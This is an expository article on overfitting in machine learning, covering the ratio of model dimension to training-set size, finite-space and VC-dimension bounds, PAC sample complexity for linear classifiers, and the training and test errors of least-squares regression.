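# Model dimension, training-set size and overfitting

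## Overfitting and the size of a hypothesis space

Overfitting is a common failure in which a statistical or machine-learning model matches its training examples more closely than it predicts new ones. A spam filter has overfitted if it sorts all of last year's email correctly but misfiles much of tomorrow's. The classical explanation is that the model's dimension, roughly the number of independent adjustments it can make to match data, is high relative to the number of training examples. A model with many adjustments and few examples can match accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data. This explanation has been challenged because neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often predict well.

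### Risk and the choice of a function

Suppose we measure a quantity y at ten values of x, and each measurement equals the height of a sine wave plus a random error. These ten pairs are the n = 10 training examples. We want a function h that predicts y at other values of x. A loss function scores each prediction, and for curves it is usually the squared difference between prediction and measurement. The empirical risk Rₙ(h) is the average loss on the training examples, and the true risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. We can calculate only the empirical risk, because we don't know the source exactly.

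A learning method picks its function from a hypothesis space H, such as all straight lines or all polynomials of degree nine. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the function in H with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In the sine-wave problem, a straight line has two coefficients and cannot follow the wave, so it does badly on both the training points and new ones. A cubic has four coefficients and can follow one full period fairly well. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all ten training points, measurement errors included. Its empirical risk is zero, but it usually swings well away from the wave between the points. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) also uses a noisy sinusoid to show one fit that is too simple, one that is about right and one that follows the data so closely that its true risk is high.

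Every line is a cubic with some coefficients equal to zero, and every cubic is likewise a ninth-degree polynomial. Raising the degree therefore never raises the lowest achievable training error, so training error is a poor guide to when to stop raising it. Practitioners estimate the true risk on a separate test set. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against treating this estimate as the true risk, since noise in the test set and repeated use of the test set can both distort it.

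### Three meanings of "overfitting"

Writers use "overfitting" for several things that often, but not always, occur together. One is a large generalisation gap, which is the true risk of the chosen function minus its empirical risk. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) defines overfitting this way. Another is excess risk that grows as the model grows. Excess risk is the true risk of the chosen function minus that of the best function in H, or in some stated larger set. For example, if true risk falls and then rises as polynomial degree increases, overfitting in this second sense starts where the risk begins to rise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the generalisation gap is itself sometimes called "excess risk".

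The gap and the excess risk can differ widely. A straight line fitted to a thousand noisy points from the sine wave will have a gap close to zero, because two coefficients cannot fit that much noise. But the line underfits, so it still predicts far worse than the wave would.

The remaining meaning of overfitting is fitting noise. Nagler's lecture notes, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2024), describe overfitting as learning patterns that come purely from chance. A function can do that and still predict well, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) shows with a short calculation. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs at a rate q, a classifier that reproduces every training label has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of at least q. The gap between the two risks is therefore at least q, however many examples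 the classifier sees. If q is 10% and such a classifier errs on 11% of new cases, its gap is 11 percentage points but its excess risk is one point. Researchers often call this "benign overfitting". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn prefer "benign interpolation", where interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

The harm from fitting noise depends on the test inputs. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, compares two tests of a curve that passes through every training point. If the test uses the same inputs with fresh measurement errors, the expected squared error is always 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the errors. One σ² comes from the training errors the curve has fitted, and the other comes from the new errors, which even a perfect predictor would incur. At new inputs,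 the excess over σ² depends on what the curve does between the training points and can be much smaller.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies interpolating methods by their excess risk, which vanishes in the benign case and settles at a moderate level in the tempered case. In the catastrophic case, test performance collapses. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) adds that benign and tempered interpolators store the same amount of label noise and differ only in their predictions at new inputs.

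### Approximation error and estimation error

Write ĥ for the function a method picks, g for the best function in H, and f for the best of all functions. Measured against f, the excess risk splits into two parts:

R(ĥ) − R(f) = [R(ĥ) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f)]

The bracket R(g) − R(f) is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the search to H. It does not depend on the data, and a larger H can lower it but not raise it. The bracket R(ĥ) − R(g) is the estimation error, which comes from having to find g from a finite sample. It tends to rise with the size of H and fall as n grows. For the straight line on the sine wave, nearly all the excess risk is approximation error, and for the ninth-degree polynomial on ten points, nearly all of it is estimation error. Training in practice also adds what *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) calls optimisation error, because the algorithm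 may stop at a function whose empirical risk is above the minimum.

The ratio of dimension to examples bears on the estimation error and the generalisation gap, but not on the approximation error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) stresses that learning theory provides guarantees against a bad choice from H, while judging that H contains anything good depends on knowledge of the subject.

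### The bound for a finite space

The simplest version of the ratio takes only a few steps to derive. Let H be finite, let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let the examples be independent. Take one function h that somebody fixed before looking at the data. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent random numbers whose expectation is R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

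P( |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

This does not yet cover the function that ERM returns, because ERM chose that function for its performance on these same examples. Scarlett (2021), in *CS5339 Lecture Notes #9*, illustrates this with a finite space of 100 classifiers, each built by a different researcher, from which someone picks the one that performs best on a single data set. Its score is partly due to luck, and luck is likely to contribute more as the number of classifiers grows.

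The remedy is to require that no function in H strays. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any of the |H| functions strays by ε or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small tolerance δ and solve for ε. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

|R(h) − Rₙ(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

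Because the statement holds for every function in H, it holds for whichever one a method picks, by ERM or any other rule. For ERM it also bounds the estimation error. If ε is the right-hand side, the true risk of ĥ is at most ε above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no higher than the empirical risk of g, which is at most ε above the true risk of g. So the true risk of ĥ is at most 2ε above that of g, the best function in the space.

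Suppose each function can be described by 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no choices. H then has 2²⁰ members, a little over a million, and ln|H| is about 13.9. With δ = 0.05, the term ln(2/δ) adds 3.7. The bound is √(17.55/2,000), about 0.094, at n = 1,000 and about 0.030 at n = 10,000. For one function fixed in advance, the bound at n = 1,000 would be 0.043, so being able to choose among a million functions roughly doubles it.

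The bound is agnostic, meaning it does not assume that H contains a perfect function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that in the realisable case, where some function in H makes no errors, a method that returns a function with no training errors has a true risk of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound has no square root, and for 20 bits and 1,000 examples it is 0.017.

### Bits of description per example

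Since ln|H| is the number of bits times ln 2, the bound depends mainly on the ratio of bits to n. Going from 20 bits and 1,000 examples to 200 bits and 10,000 examples lowers the bound only from 0.094 to 0.084. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) also interprets the logarithm as the number of bits needed to specify any function in the space.

A counting argument shows why it makes sense to measure the size of a hypothesis space in bits. A thousand examples with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and a space of a million functions can produce at most a million of those labellings. If the labels were coin flips, the chance that any function in the space matched them all would be negligible, so luck is a poor explanation for a match. The argument weakens as the functions take more bits to describe. Past about 2.9 bits per example,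 the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. A model that stores each parameter as an unrestricted 32-bit number reaches that point with one parameter for every eleven examples.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The task is to predict the output for 0 from three observations, in which 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Polynomials up to degree three have four coefficients, so there are 19⁴ = 130,321 of them. Nineteen fit all three observations, and each gives a different answer at 0, so a polynomial's perfect fit is no evidence that its answer at 0 is right. Straight lines have only two coefficients, fewer than the number of observations,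 and of the 19² = 361 lines only y = x fits.

The same case shows a limit of the argument. There are also 361 polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, with a and b free, and one of them fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9. The finite-space bound is identical for this family and for the lines, so it gives no reason to prefer either. If the truth is y = x, the cubic family will have high training error on most samples of three or more points, and if the truth is that cubic, the lines will. (The cubic family was built around the three observations, which breaks one condition of the bound as used here, since it applies only to a space chosen before seeing the data.) A small space keeps the generalization gap small, but the approximation error depends on which functions are in the space.

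Real-valued coefficients make H infinite, so its size can no longer be measured by counting functions. For classifiers, ln|H| is replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. For least-squares regression, the usual measure is degrees of freedom. "Effective dimension" is a general term for such measures of how much freedom a model uses to fit data, as distinct from its number of parameters.

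### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that the ratio of model dimension to training-set size explains overfitting has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the generalisation gap grows with this ratio within one family of models, such as polynomials of rising degree. The strong form is that the ratio matters more than the noise in the data, the structure of the data, the size of the weights or the training method in determining which models overfit.

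Neither form is a theorem, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be, and the gap can be small even when the bound is high. Theory does support the weak form, at least as a statement about worst cases, since the bound rises with the ratio. How closely real gaps follow the bound is an open question.

The strong form goes well beyond the mathematics, though it has guided practice. Sterkenburg recalls that Yann LeCun and colleagues, who built an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits in 1989, had a basic design principle of cutting free parameters as far as they could without greatly reducing the network's computational power. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the strong form by pointing out that limited capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A particular source may be much easier to learn from than the worst one,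 and a method with an enormous space can do well on it. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, it remains unclear after much investigation whether explanations based on limited capacity apply to practical neural networks at all, and there are serious results on both sides.

Noise and the training method are rival explanations for overfitting. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) finds that an accurate method has to fit its training data very closely when the noise is close to zero, but that the same close fit does harm when the noise is large. Dimension and sample size can be the same in both cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted three regression problems at a range of sample sizes with second-order polynomials, fifteenth-order polynomials, and fifteenth-order polynomials with a penalty that grows with the order of the coefficient. The penalised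 version did at least as well as the other two in every case. It has as many coefficients as the plain fifteenth-order polynomial, so the ratio of coefficients to training examples cannot explain the difference between them.

Wilson supplies the mathematics for a defence of the ratio. Each function h gets a weight P(h) before we see the data, and the weights sum to at most one. A bound of the same shape then holds with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. Equal weights give the finite-space formula, while unequal weights make ln(1/P(h)) small for a favoured function even in a vast space. If simple curves are favoured, the penalised polynomial has a low dimension by this measure whenever it settles on one, and the experiment no longer counts against the strong form.

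Whether the strong form holds therefore depends largely on how one measures dimension. With the raw parameter count, it is easy to test and, in Wilson's experiment, wrong. An effective dimension that accounts for the penalty, the size of the weights and the training method can make the strong form fit the results, but only by including the rival explanations in the measure. A fair test requires choosing the measure without using the test error it is supposed to predict.

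## A linear classifier and the number of examples it needs

A linear classifier separates two classes of input with a flat boundary. For an input with k features, it computes w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The inputs that get +1 fill one side of the boundary, so the hypothesis space is the set of half-spaces in k dimensions. The weights are real numbers, so the finite-space bound does not apply directly.

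In *CS229 Lecture notes*, Ng uses the finite precision of stored weights to estimate how many examples a linear classifier needs. A classifier on ten features has eleven weights, which take 704 bits at 64 bits each, so there are at most 2⁷⁰⁴ classifiers. The finite-space bound then implies that the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of weights. Ng considers this conclusion roughly correct but the argument unsatisfying, because it depends on how we parameterize the model. If we replace every weight wᵢ by uᵢ² − vᵢ², we get the same half-spaces from 22 parameters, but the number of bits doubles. A better measure would depend only on the functions themselves.

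### Shattering and VC dimension

Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled +1 or −1 in eight ways, and for each labelling some straight line separates the +1 points from the −1 points. A hypothesis space shatters a set of points if every labelling of the points comes from some function in the space, so the half-planes shatter these three points. The VC dimension d of a hypothesis space is the size of the largest set that it shatters, and it is infinite if the space shatters sets of every size. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory around 1970.

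A hypothesis space has VC dimension at least d if it shatters at least one set of d points. The corners of a triangle therefore show that half-planes have VC dimension at least 3, even though no half-plane gives the middle of three points on a line a different label from the two outer ones. Intervals on the number line, which label everything between their endpoints +1, are a simpler space. They shatter any two points but cannot include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

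Half-spaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1. The VC dimension d is at least this large because half-spaces can produce any labels on the origin and the k points that have one feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. If the origin has label y₀ and the other points have labels y₁, …, yₖ, each +1 or −1, the weights w₀ = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ produce those labels. The classifier computes y₀/2 at the origin, which has the sign of y₀, and y₀/2 + yᵢ at the i-th of the other points, which has the sign of yᵢ.

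For any k + 2 points with k features, there is a labeling that no half-space can produce. Appending a 1 to each point's features gives k + 2 vectors of length k + 1, which must be linearly dependent, so there are coefficients aᵢ, not all zero, with Σaᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢ = 0. Some of the coefficients are positive and some negative, because they sum to zero. If a half-space gave the label +1 to the points with positive coefficients and −1 to the rest, Σaᵢ(w₀ + w·xᵢ) would be positive, since each negative coefficient would multiply a negative number and no other term could be negative. But this sum equals w₀Σaᵢ + w·Σaᵢxᵢ, which is zero.

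A linear classifier on ten features has VC dimension d = 11, however we write its weights. The VC dimension can be far below the number of bits needed to specify a function. A finite space H needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter d points, so d is at most log₂|H|. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of linear classifiers whose k features are all 0 or 1, of which there are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2). For k = 100, it takes at least 4,950 bits to specify one of them, while d is at most 101.

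For half-spaces d equals the number of weights, but this doesn't hold for every space of classifiers. The classifiers sign(sin(ωx)) have one parameter ω and one feature x, yet they can produce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To get a given labelling, we start with 1, add 10ⁱ for every point 10⁻ⁱ labelled −1, and multiply the total by π to get ω. For the labels −1, +1, −1 this gives ω = 1,011π. At x = 0.1 the angle is 101.1π, which is equivalent to 1.1π, so its sine is negative. At 0.01 the angle is 10.11π and the sine is positive, and at 0.001 it is 1.011π and the sine is negative. This works for any number of points because the digits of ω/π encode the labels, so the space has infinite VC dimension. If ω is stored in 64 bits, the space can shatter at most 64 points, which is still a lot for one parameter.

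### How many examples are enough

In the realisable case, ERM returns a half-space with no training errors. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that ensures, for every source of data, that this half-space has a true risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The true risk here is the error rate on new inputs. Learning theorists call this framework "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

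The proof for finite spaces added up a failure probability for each function, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. But n points have only finitely many labellings. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that functions in H produce on any n points. Up to n = d it equals 2ⁿ. Beyond d it grows much more slowly, by a result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma:

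Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and e is about 2.718. The proof is by induction. We set aside one of the n points, x, and look at the labellings of the other n − 1. Each of these occurs with either one label at x or both, so the total number of labellings is the number on the n − 1 points plus the number that occur with both. The labellings that occur with both form a family whose VC dimension is at most d − 1, because if they shattered d points, H would shatter those points together with x. Applying the lemma to each count and adding the results gives the sum above, by the rule that builds Pascal's triangle.

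For d = 11 and 100 points, the lemma allows at most 1.6 × 10¹⁴ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings, so, as with finite spaces, luck is a poor explanation for a perfect match.

A function's true risk depends on inputs outside the training set, so we still need to connect the training examples to new ones. To do this, we imagine a second sample of n examples. Suppose some function has true risk above ε but makes no errors on the first sample. If n is at least 2/ε, this function makes at least εn/2 errors on the second sample with probability above one half. So the probability that such a function exists is at most twice the probability that some function makes no errors on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second. The latter event involves only 2n points, which H can label in at most Π(2n) ways.

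Now keep the 2n points fixed and shuffle them between the two samples. The shuffle changes no probabilities, because the examples are independent draws from one source. Take any labelling that makes r errors on the 2n points. All r errors land in the second sample with probability at most 2⁻ʳ, and r is at least εn/2. Summing over the labellings gives

P(some function with true risk above ε has no training errors) ≤ 2 Π(2n) 2^(−εn/2) ≤ 2 (2en/d)ᵈ 2^(−εn/2)

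The factor (2en/d)ᵈ grows like a power of n and the factor 2^(−εn/2) shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below any δ.

For half-spaces in ten dimensions (d = 11), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality is satisfied at about 2,350 examples. A simplified formula that Blumer and colleagues derive from the same inequality gives about 6,180. For comparison, d/ε is 110. Doubling d to 22 raises the requirement to about 4,570, so the number of examples per dimension stays nearly constant, as the classical explanation of overfitting predicts. With d back at 11, lowering ε to 0.01 raises the requirement somewhat more than tenfold, to about 31,700.

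Blumer and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is also necessary for learning, apart from trivial spaces. When d is infinite, as for the sine classifiers, no number of examples is enough for every source of data and every target. Such a space may still be learnable in a weaker sense, where the number of examples can depend on the target. For example, finite unions of intervals on a line have infinite VC dimension, but a practical method learns a union of a few intervals from a fairly small sample. The method needs more examples when the target has more intervals, so no single sample size is enough for the whole space.

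### How many examples are necessary

In the worst case, no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples than the upper bound. Suppose the inputs come only from a set of d points that H shatters, all equally likely. Every labelling of the points is possible, so the labels of the points in the training set carry no information about the others. A learner that has seen half of the points can only guess the rest. On average it gets half of those wrong, so its error rate is 25%.

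For half-spaces, such a set could be the origin and the k points with a single nonzero feature. Suppose each customer belongs to exactly one of k categories, and each category has its own weight. Data about one category is then almost no help with another, and the classifier is in effect a lookup table. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, makes learning harder still by making the informative points rare. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. With (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, a learner draws from the rare points (d − 1)/4 times on average, so there is a substantial chance that it sees no more than half of them. When that happens, its expected error is at least 2ε. Any sensible learner gets the common point right, so its error is at most 8ε. For the average to reach 2ε, the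 error must then be above ε in more than a seventh of these cases.

Any learner therefore needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, even if it has unlimited computing power or returns functions outside H. Blumer and colleagues give a different lower bound, (1 − ε)/ε · ln(1/δ), which can be proved with just two functions. If the two disagree only on an input of probability ε, the learner cannot choose between them until that input appears among its examples.

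In the ten-dimensional example, the second formula gives 27 examples. The first gives only 3, even at the stricter δ = 0.01 it requires. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues remark that they made no serious attempt to optimise the constants. The theorems thus place the requirement between 27 and 2,350, a wide range for a problem this simple. They are much more informative about how the requirement scales with d.

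### What ERM costs compared with the best learner

The upper bound on ERM has a factor ln(1/ε) that the lower bounds lack. For some spaces this factor is necessary. Let there be d/ε equally likely inputs, all with the true label +1, and let H contain every classifier that gives −1 to at most d of them. Its VC dimension is d. In the worst case, ERM returns a classifier that gives −1 to d inputs missing from the training set. This classifier makes no training errors, and its true risk is exactly ε. This stays possible until fewer than d inputs remain unseen, which takes about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. With d = 11 and ε = 0.1, there are 110 inputs, and ERM can return such a classifier until the training set has about 253 examples.

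*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the factor with a different method, closing a gap that had been open for decades. The method trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. If one classifier errs on some region of the inputs, a second classifier is unlikely to err in the same places, because its training data includes examples from that region that the first did not use. The vote fails only where many of the classifiers are wrong together, which is rarer than any one of them being wrong. A majority vote of several half-spaces is usually not a half-space, so the resulting classifier is usually outside H.

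Hanneke's method needs about n^0.79 classifiers, or roughly 470 for 2,350 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, an old and common technique, does as well up to a constant factor. Bagging draws random samples from the training set with replacement, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. About 210 classifiers are enough for n = 2,350 and δ = 0.05. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that a majority vote of only three classifiers is optimal.

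In the agnostic case, the goal is a risk at most ε above that of the best function in H. The second-sample argument gives a generalisation gap of order √((d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n). A finer argument called chaining, which groups functions that agree on most inputs, removes the ln(n/d). The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε², because it takes about 1/ε² flips to tell a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is higher by ε. The table gives the number of examples needed in the worst case, up to constant factors.

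| Setting | ERM | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

The number of examples needed can grow like 1/ε² even without label noise. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study problems where every input has one fixed correct label but the labelling rule may lie outside H. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter of H, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for half-spaces on continuous features, this number still grows at least like ln(1/δ)/ε². With a finite diameter K and a fixed d, a method that partly memorises the training labels needs only about K^(1/3)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

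The table covers only the cases where the best achievable error is zero or unrestricted. Most real problems are in between, with some small best error τ. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that ERM is not optimal in this case. Leaving out δ and lower-order terms, its excess risk can be as large as √(τ d ln(1/τ)/n), while the lower bound for all learners is √(τ d/n). The gap is a factor of √(ln(1/τ)), which is about 2.1 when τ is 1%, and ERM needs about 4.6 times as many examples to make up for it. The same gap can arise for every method that returns a member of H. In the hard case there are about d/τ inputs, and the right answer is always +1, but each function in H gives −1 to exactly d of them, so a method confined to H has to pick d inputs to get wrong.

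Their own algorithm looks for two nearly optimal classifiers that disagree on many inputs. If no such pair exists, all nearly optimal classifiers agree on most inputs, and ERM does better than its general guarantee. If a pair exists, exactly one of the two is wrong on each input where they disagree. This accounts for part of their error and leaves an easier problem on the inputs where they agree. The algorithm repeats the search on those inputs and finally trains separate classifiers for the agreed and the disputed inputs. It achieves the optimal rate except when τ is very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) gives a method that is optimal for every τ, up to a constant.

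That constant is 7 × 10⁸. With d = 11, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0, their guaranteed error rate falls below 100% only after about ten billion examples. They wanted to establish the form of the dependence on d, n and τ, and the formula is not useful for deciding how much data to collect.

### Why the bounds are loose

A bound of 2,350 examples is less extreme, but still far more than a ten-feature classifier usually needs. In *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, Bottou (2014) observes that the theory's main theorems often give very loose bounds on practical problems. Holden and Niranjan (1994) called the early predictions of sample size "rather impractical".

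Part of the slack comes from the proof. The finite-space argument for the realisable case has a failure probability that shrinks like e^(−εn), while the second-sample argument has 2^(−εn/2), which is about e^(−0.35εn). This difference alone raises the required n nearly threefold. The union bound also adds up the failure probabilities of labellings that differ at a single point, as if they never failed together. The lemma's overestimate of the number of labellings matters less. Half-spaces in ten dimensions produce at most 2(C(2n−1,0) + … + C(2n−1,10)) labellings of 2n points, and using this exact maximum instead of the lemma lowers the requirement only from about 2,350 examples to about 2,100.

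Blumer and colleagues solve one case directly and show that it needs far fewer examples than the general bound suggests. The task is to learn what counts as "medium build" from examples of men's heights and weights, where the true rule is a range of heights combined with a range of weights. The hypothesis space is the set of upright rectangles in the plane, with d = 4. Their method returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. Its only errors are in the strips it misses along the four sides of the true rectangle, and from this they calculate that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 175 examples, while the general bound for d = 4 gives about 930.

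Much of the rest comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every source of data. The lower bound relied on inputs so isolated that knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. If the features vary continuously and the inputs fill the space evenly, each example also constrains the labels of its neighbours. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues study the learning curve, which gives the probability of a mistake as a function of the number of examples. Around 1990, statistical physicists calculated such curves for the perceptron, a linear classifier whose training algorithm adjusts it after each mistake. They assumed that the inputs follow a symmetric bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions and that the labels are determined by a hidden half-space whose boundary passes through the origin.

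If the learner picks at random among the half-spaces with no training errors, its error rate approaches about 0.62k/n as n/k grows. The error rate of the best possible predictions approaches about 0.44k/n. At k = 10, an error rate of 10% takes roughly 60 examples with the random choice and 45 with the best predictions. These formulas are limits for many dimensions and many examples per dimension, so they are only approximate at k = 10, but the typical requirement is about a fortieth of the worst-case bound and about half of d/ε.

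The typical curve has the same form as the best worst-case rate, a constant times dimension over n, with no logarithm. So for this classifier and these inputs, the ratio of dimension to examples predicts the error. The VC bound has the right shape, but its constant is much too large.

### Measuring the VC dimension

The VC dimension of half-spaces follows from a short proof, but for many other classes of classifiers nobody can calculate it exactly. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, proposed measuring it by experiment. They take two data sets of equal size n, find the largest difference that any classifier in the class has between its error rates on the two sets, and repeat this for various n. They then fit a theoretical curve to the measurements. The curve depends on n and the VC dimension d only through the ratio n/d, and the value of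 d that fits best is the estimate.

The shape of the curve follows from the definition of shattering. If H shatters all 2n points together, some classifier gets every label right on one set and every label wrong on the other, so the largest difference in error rate is 1. With d = 11, this can happen for two sets of five points. Once n exceeds d/2, H can no longer produce every labelling of the 2n points, and the largest difference falls towards zero as n grows. A larger d stretches the same curve to larger n.

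Ordinary training can find the largest difference if all the labels in the second set are flipped first. The classifier is then trained to make as few errors as possible on both sets together. An error on a flipped label is a correct answer on the original one, so if the lowest combined error rate is E, the largest difference is 1 − 2E. If training doesn't come close to the true minimum, the measured difference will be too small, and so will the estimate of d.

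Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on several types of linear classifier, for which there is a theoretical result to compare against. *The Role of Critical Sets in Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theory* describes a later simulation protocol for estimating an effective VC dimension, including how to calibrate the fitted curve.

A measurement of this kind depends on the inputs. Suppose the data have 100 features but all the inputs lie in a three-dimensional plane. The half-spaces of the full space then act as half-spaces in three dimensions, so the measured value should be near 4, although the formula k + 1 gives 101. The measured quantity is therefore an effective dimension. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues similarly attribute the capacity of a linear classifier to the properties of the input space, the structure of the classifier and the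 learning algorithm. They adjust all three to suit the amount of data in a handwritten-digit task.

### Rules of thumb

Practitioners seldom compute any of these bounds. Ng teaches the rule that a method that tries to minimise training error needs a number of examples roughly linear in its number of parameters. The rule relies on the theorem that the number of examples needed is linear in the VC dimension d, for fixed ε and δ. It also relies on the observation that for most hypothesis spaces, parameterised in a reasonable way, d is roughly linear in the number of parameters. The sine classifiers and the doubled weights uᵢ² − vᵢ² are exceptions to this observation. The VC dimension of a decision tree depends on its number of leaves, and that of a neural network depends on its depth as well as its number of weights.

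A more specific rule is to collect ten examples per dimension. This matches the rate d/ε at ε = 0.1, with the constant set to one and the dependence on δ ignored. No theorem here justifies that constant, and the rule rests mainly on experience with problems that are easier than the worst case. For ten features, d = 11 and the rule gives n = 110, where the typical perceptron curve has an error rate of about 6%. The VC bound is uninformative at that n because it exceeds 100%. It falls below 50%, the error rate of coin flipping, only at about 350 examples, or 32 per dimension.

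The rule is also less safe when the labels are noisy or the true boundary is far from flat. In this agnostic case, the worst-case excess risk is of order √(d/n), and √(d/n) is 0.32 at ten examples per dimension. Halving the excess risk takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many at the realisable rate.

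## Least-squares regression with fewer features than examples

For linear classifiers, the worst-case bounds grow with dimension and shrink with the number of examples in the right way, but their constants are far too large. Least-squares regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features and picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the n training examples. If p is below n and the true relationship is linear, we can calculate the average training and test errors exactly from just p, n and the amount of noise.

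### The hat matrix

Put the training inputs in a table X with n rows and p columns, and the training labels in a vector y. Suppose y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and the n entries of ε are uncorrelated errors with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The least-squares weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

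Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. Its i-th diagonal entry is the weight that the i-th training label has in its own fitted value. The trace, which is the sum of these entries, equals p. To see this, move the first factor of the product to the end, which never changes a trace:

tr(H) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = p

The last step holds because a matrix times its inverse is the identity, which here has p ones on its diagonal. On average, each label has a weight of p/n in its own fitted value. With 100 examples, this weight is 10% for ten features and 90% for ninety.

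### Error on old and new inputs

The fitted values differ from the true values Xβ by Hε, because H leaves Xβ unchanged. The training residuals are therefore y − ŷ = (I − H)ε. H is a projection, so applying it twice is the same as applying it once, and the expected sum of squared residuals is σ² tr(I − H) = σ²(n − p). The average training error is σ²(1 − p/n), which is below the noise level σ² because the model has partly fit the noise.

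If we keep the same inputs but draw new labels, each new label has independent noise of variance σ². The fitted values differ from the true values by Hε, whose expected squared length is σ²p, so the expected squared error per new label is σ²(1 + p/n). This is above σ² by σ²p/n, the same amount by which the expected training error is below it.

At a new input x₀, the noise in the weights adds σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ to the expected squared error. Averaging over x₀ gives σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are Gaussian with mean zero, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages to Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). Σ then cancels, so the error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) whether or not the features are correlated. The table gives all three errors for n = 100 and σ² = 1.

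| p | Training error, 1 − p/n | Same inputs, new labels, 1 + p/n | New inputs, 1 + p/(n − p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |

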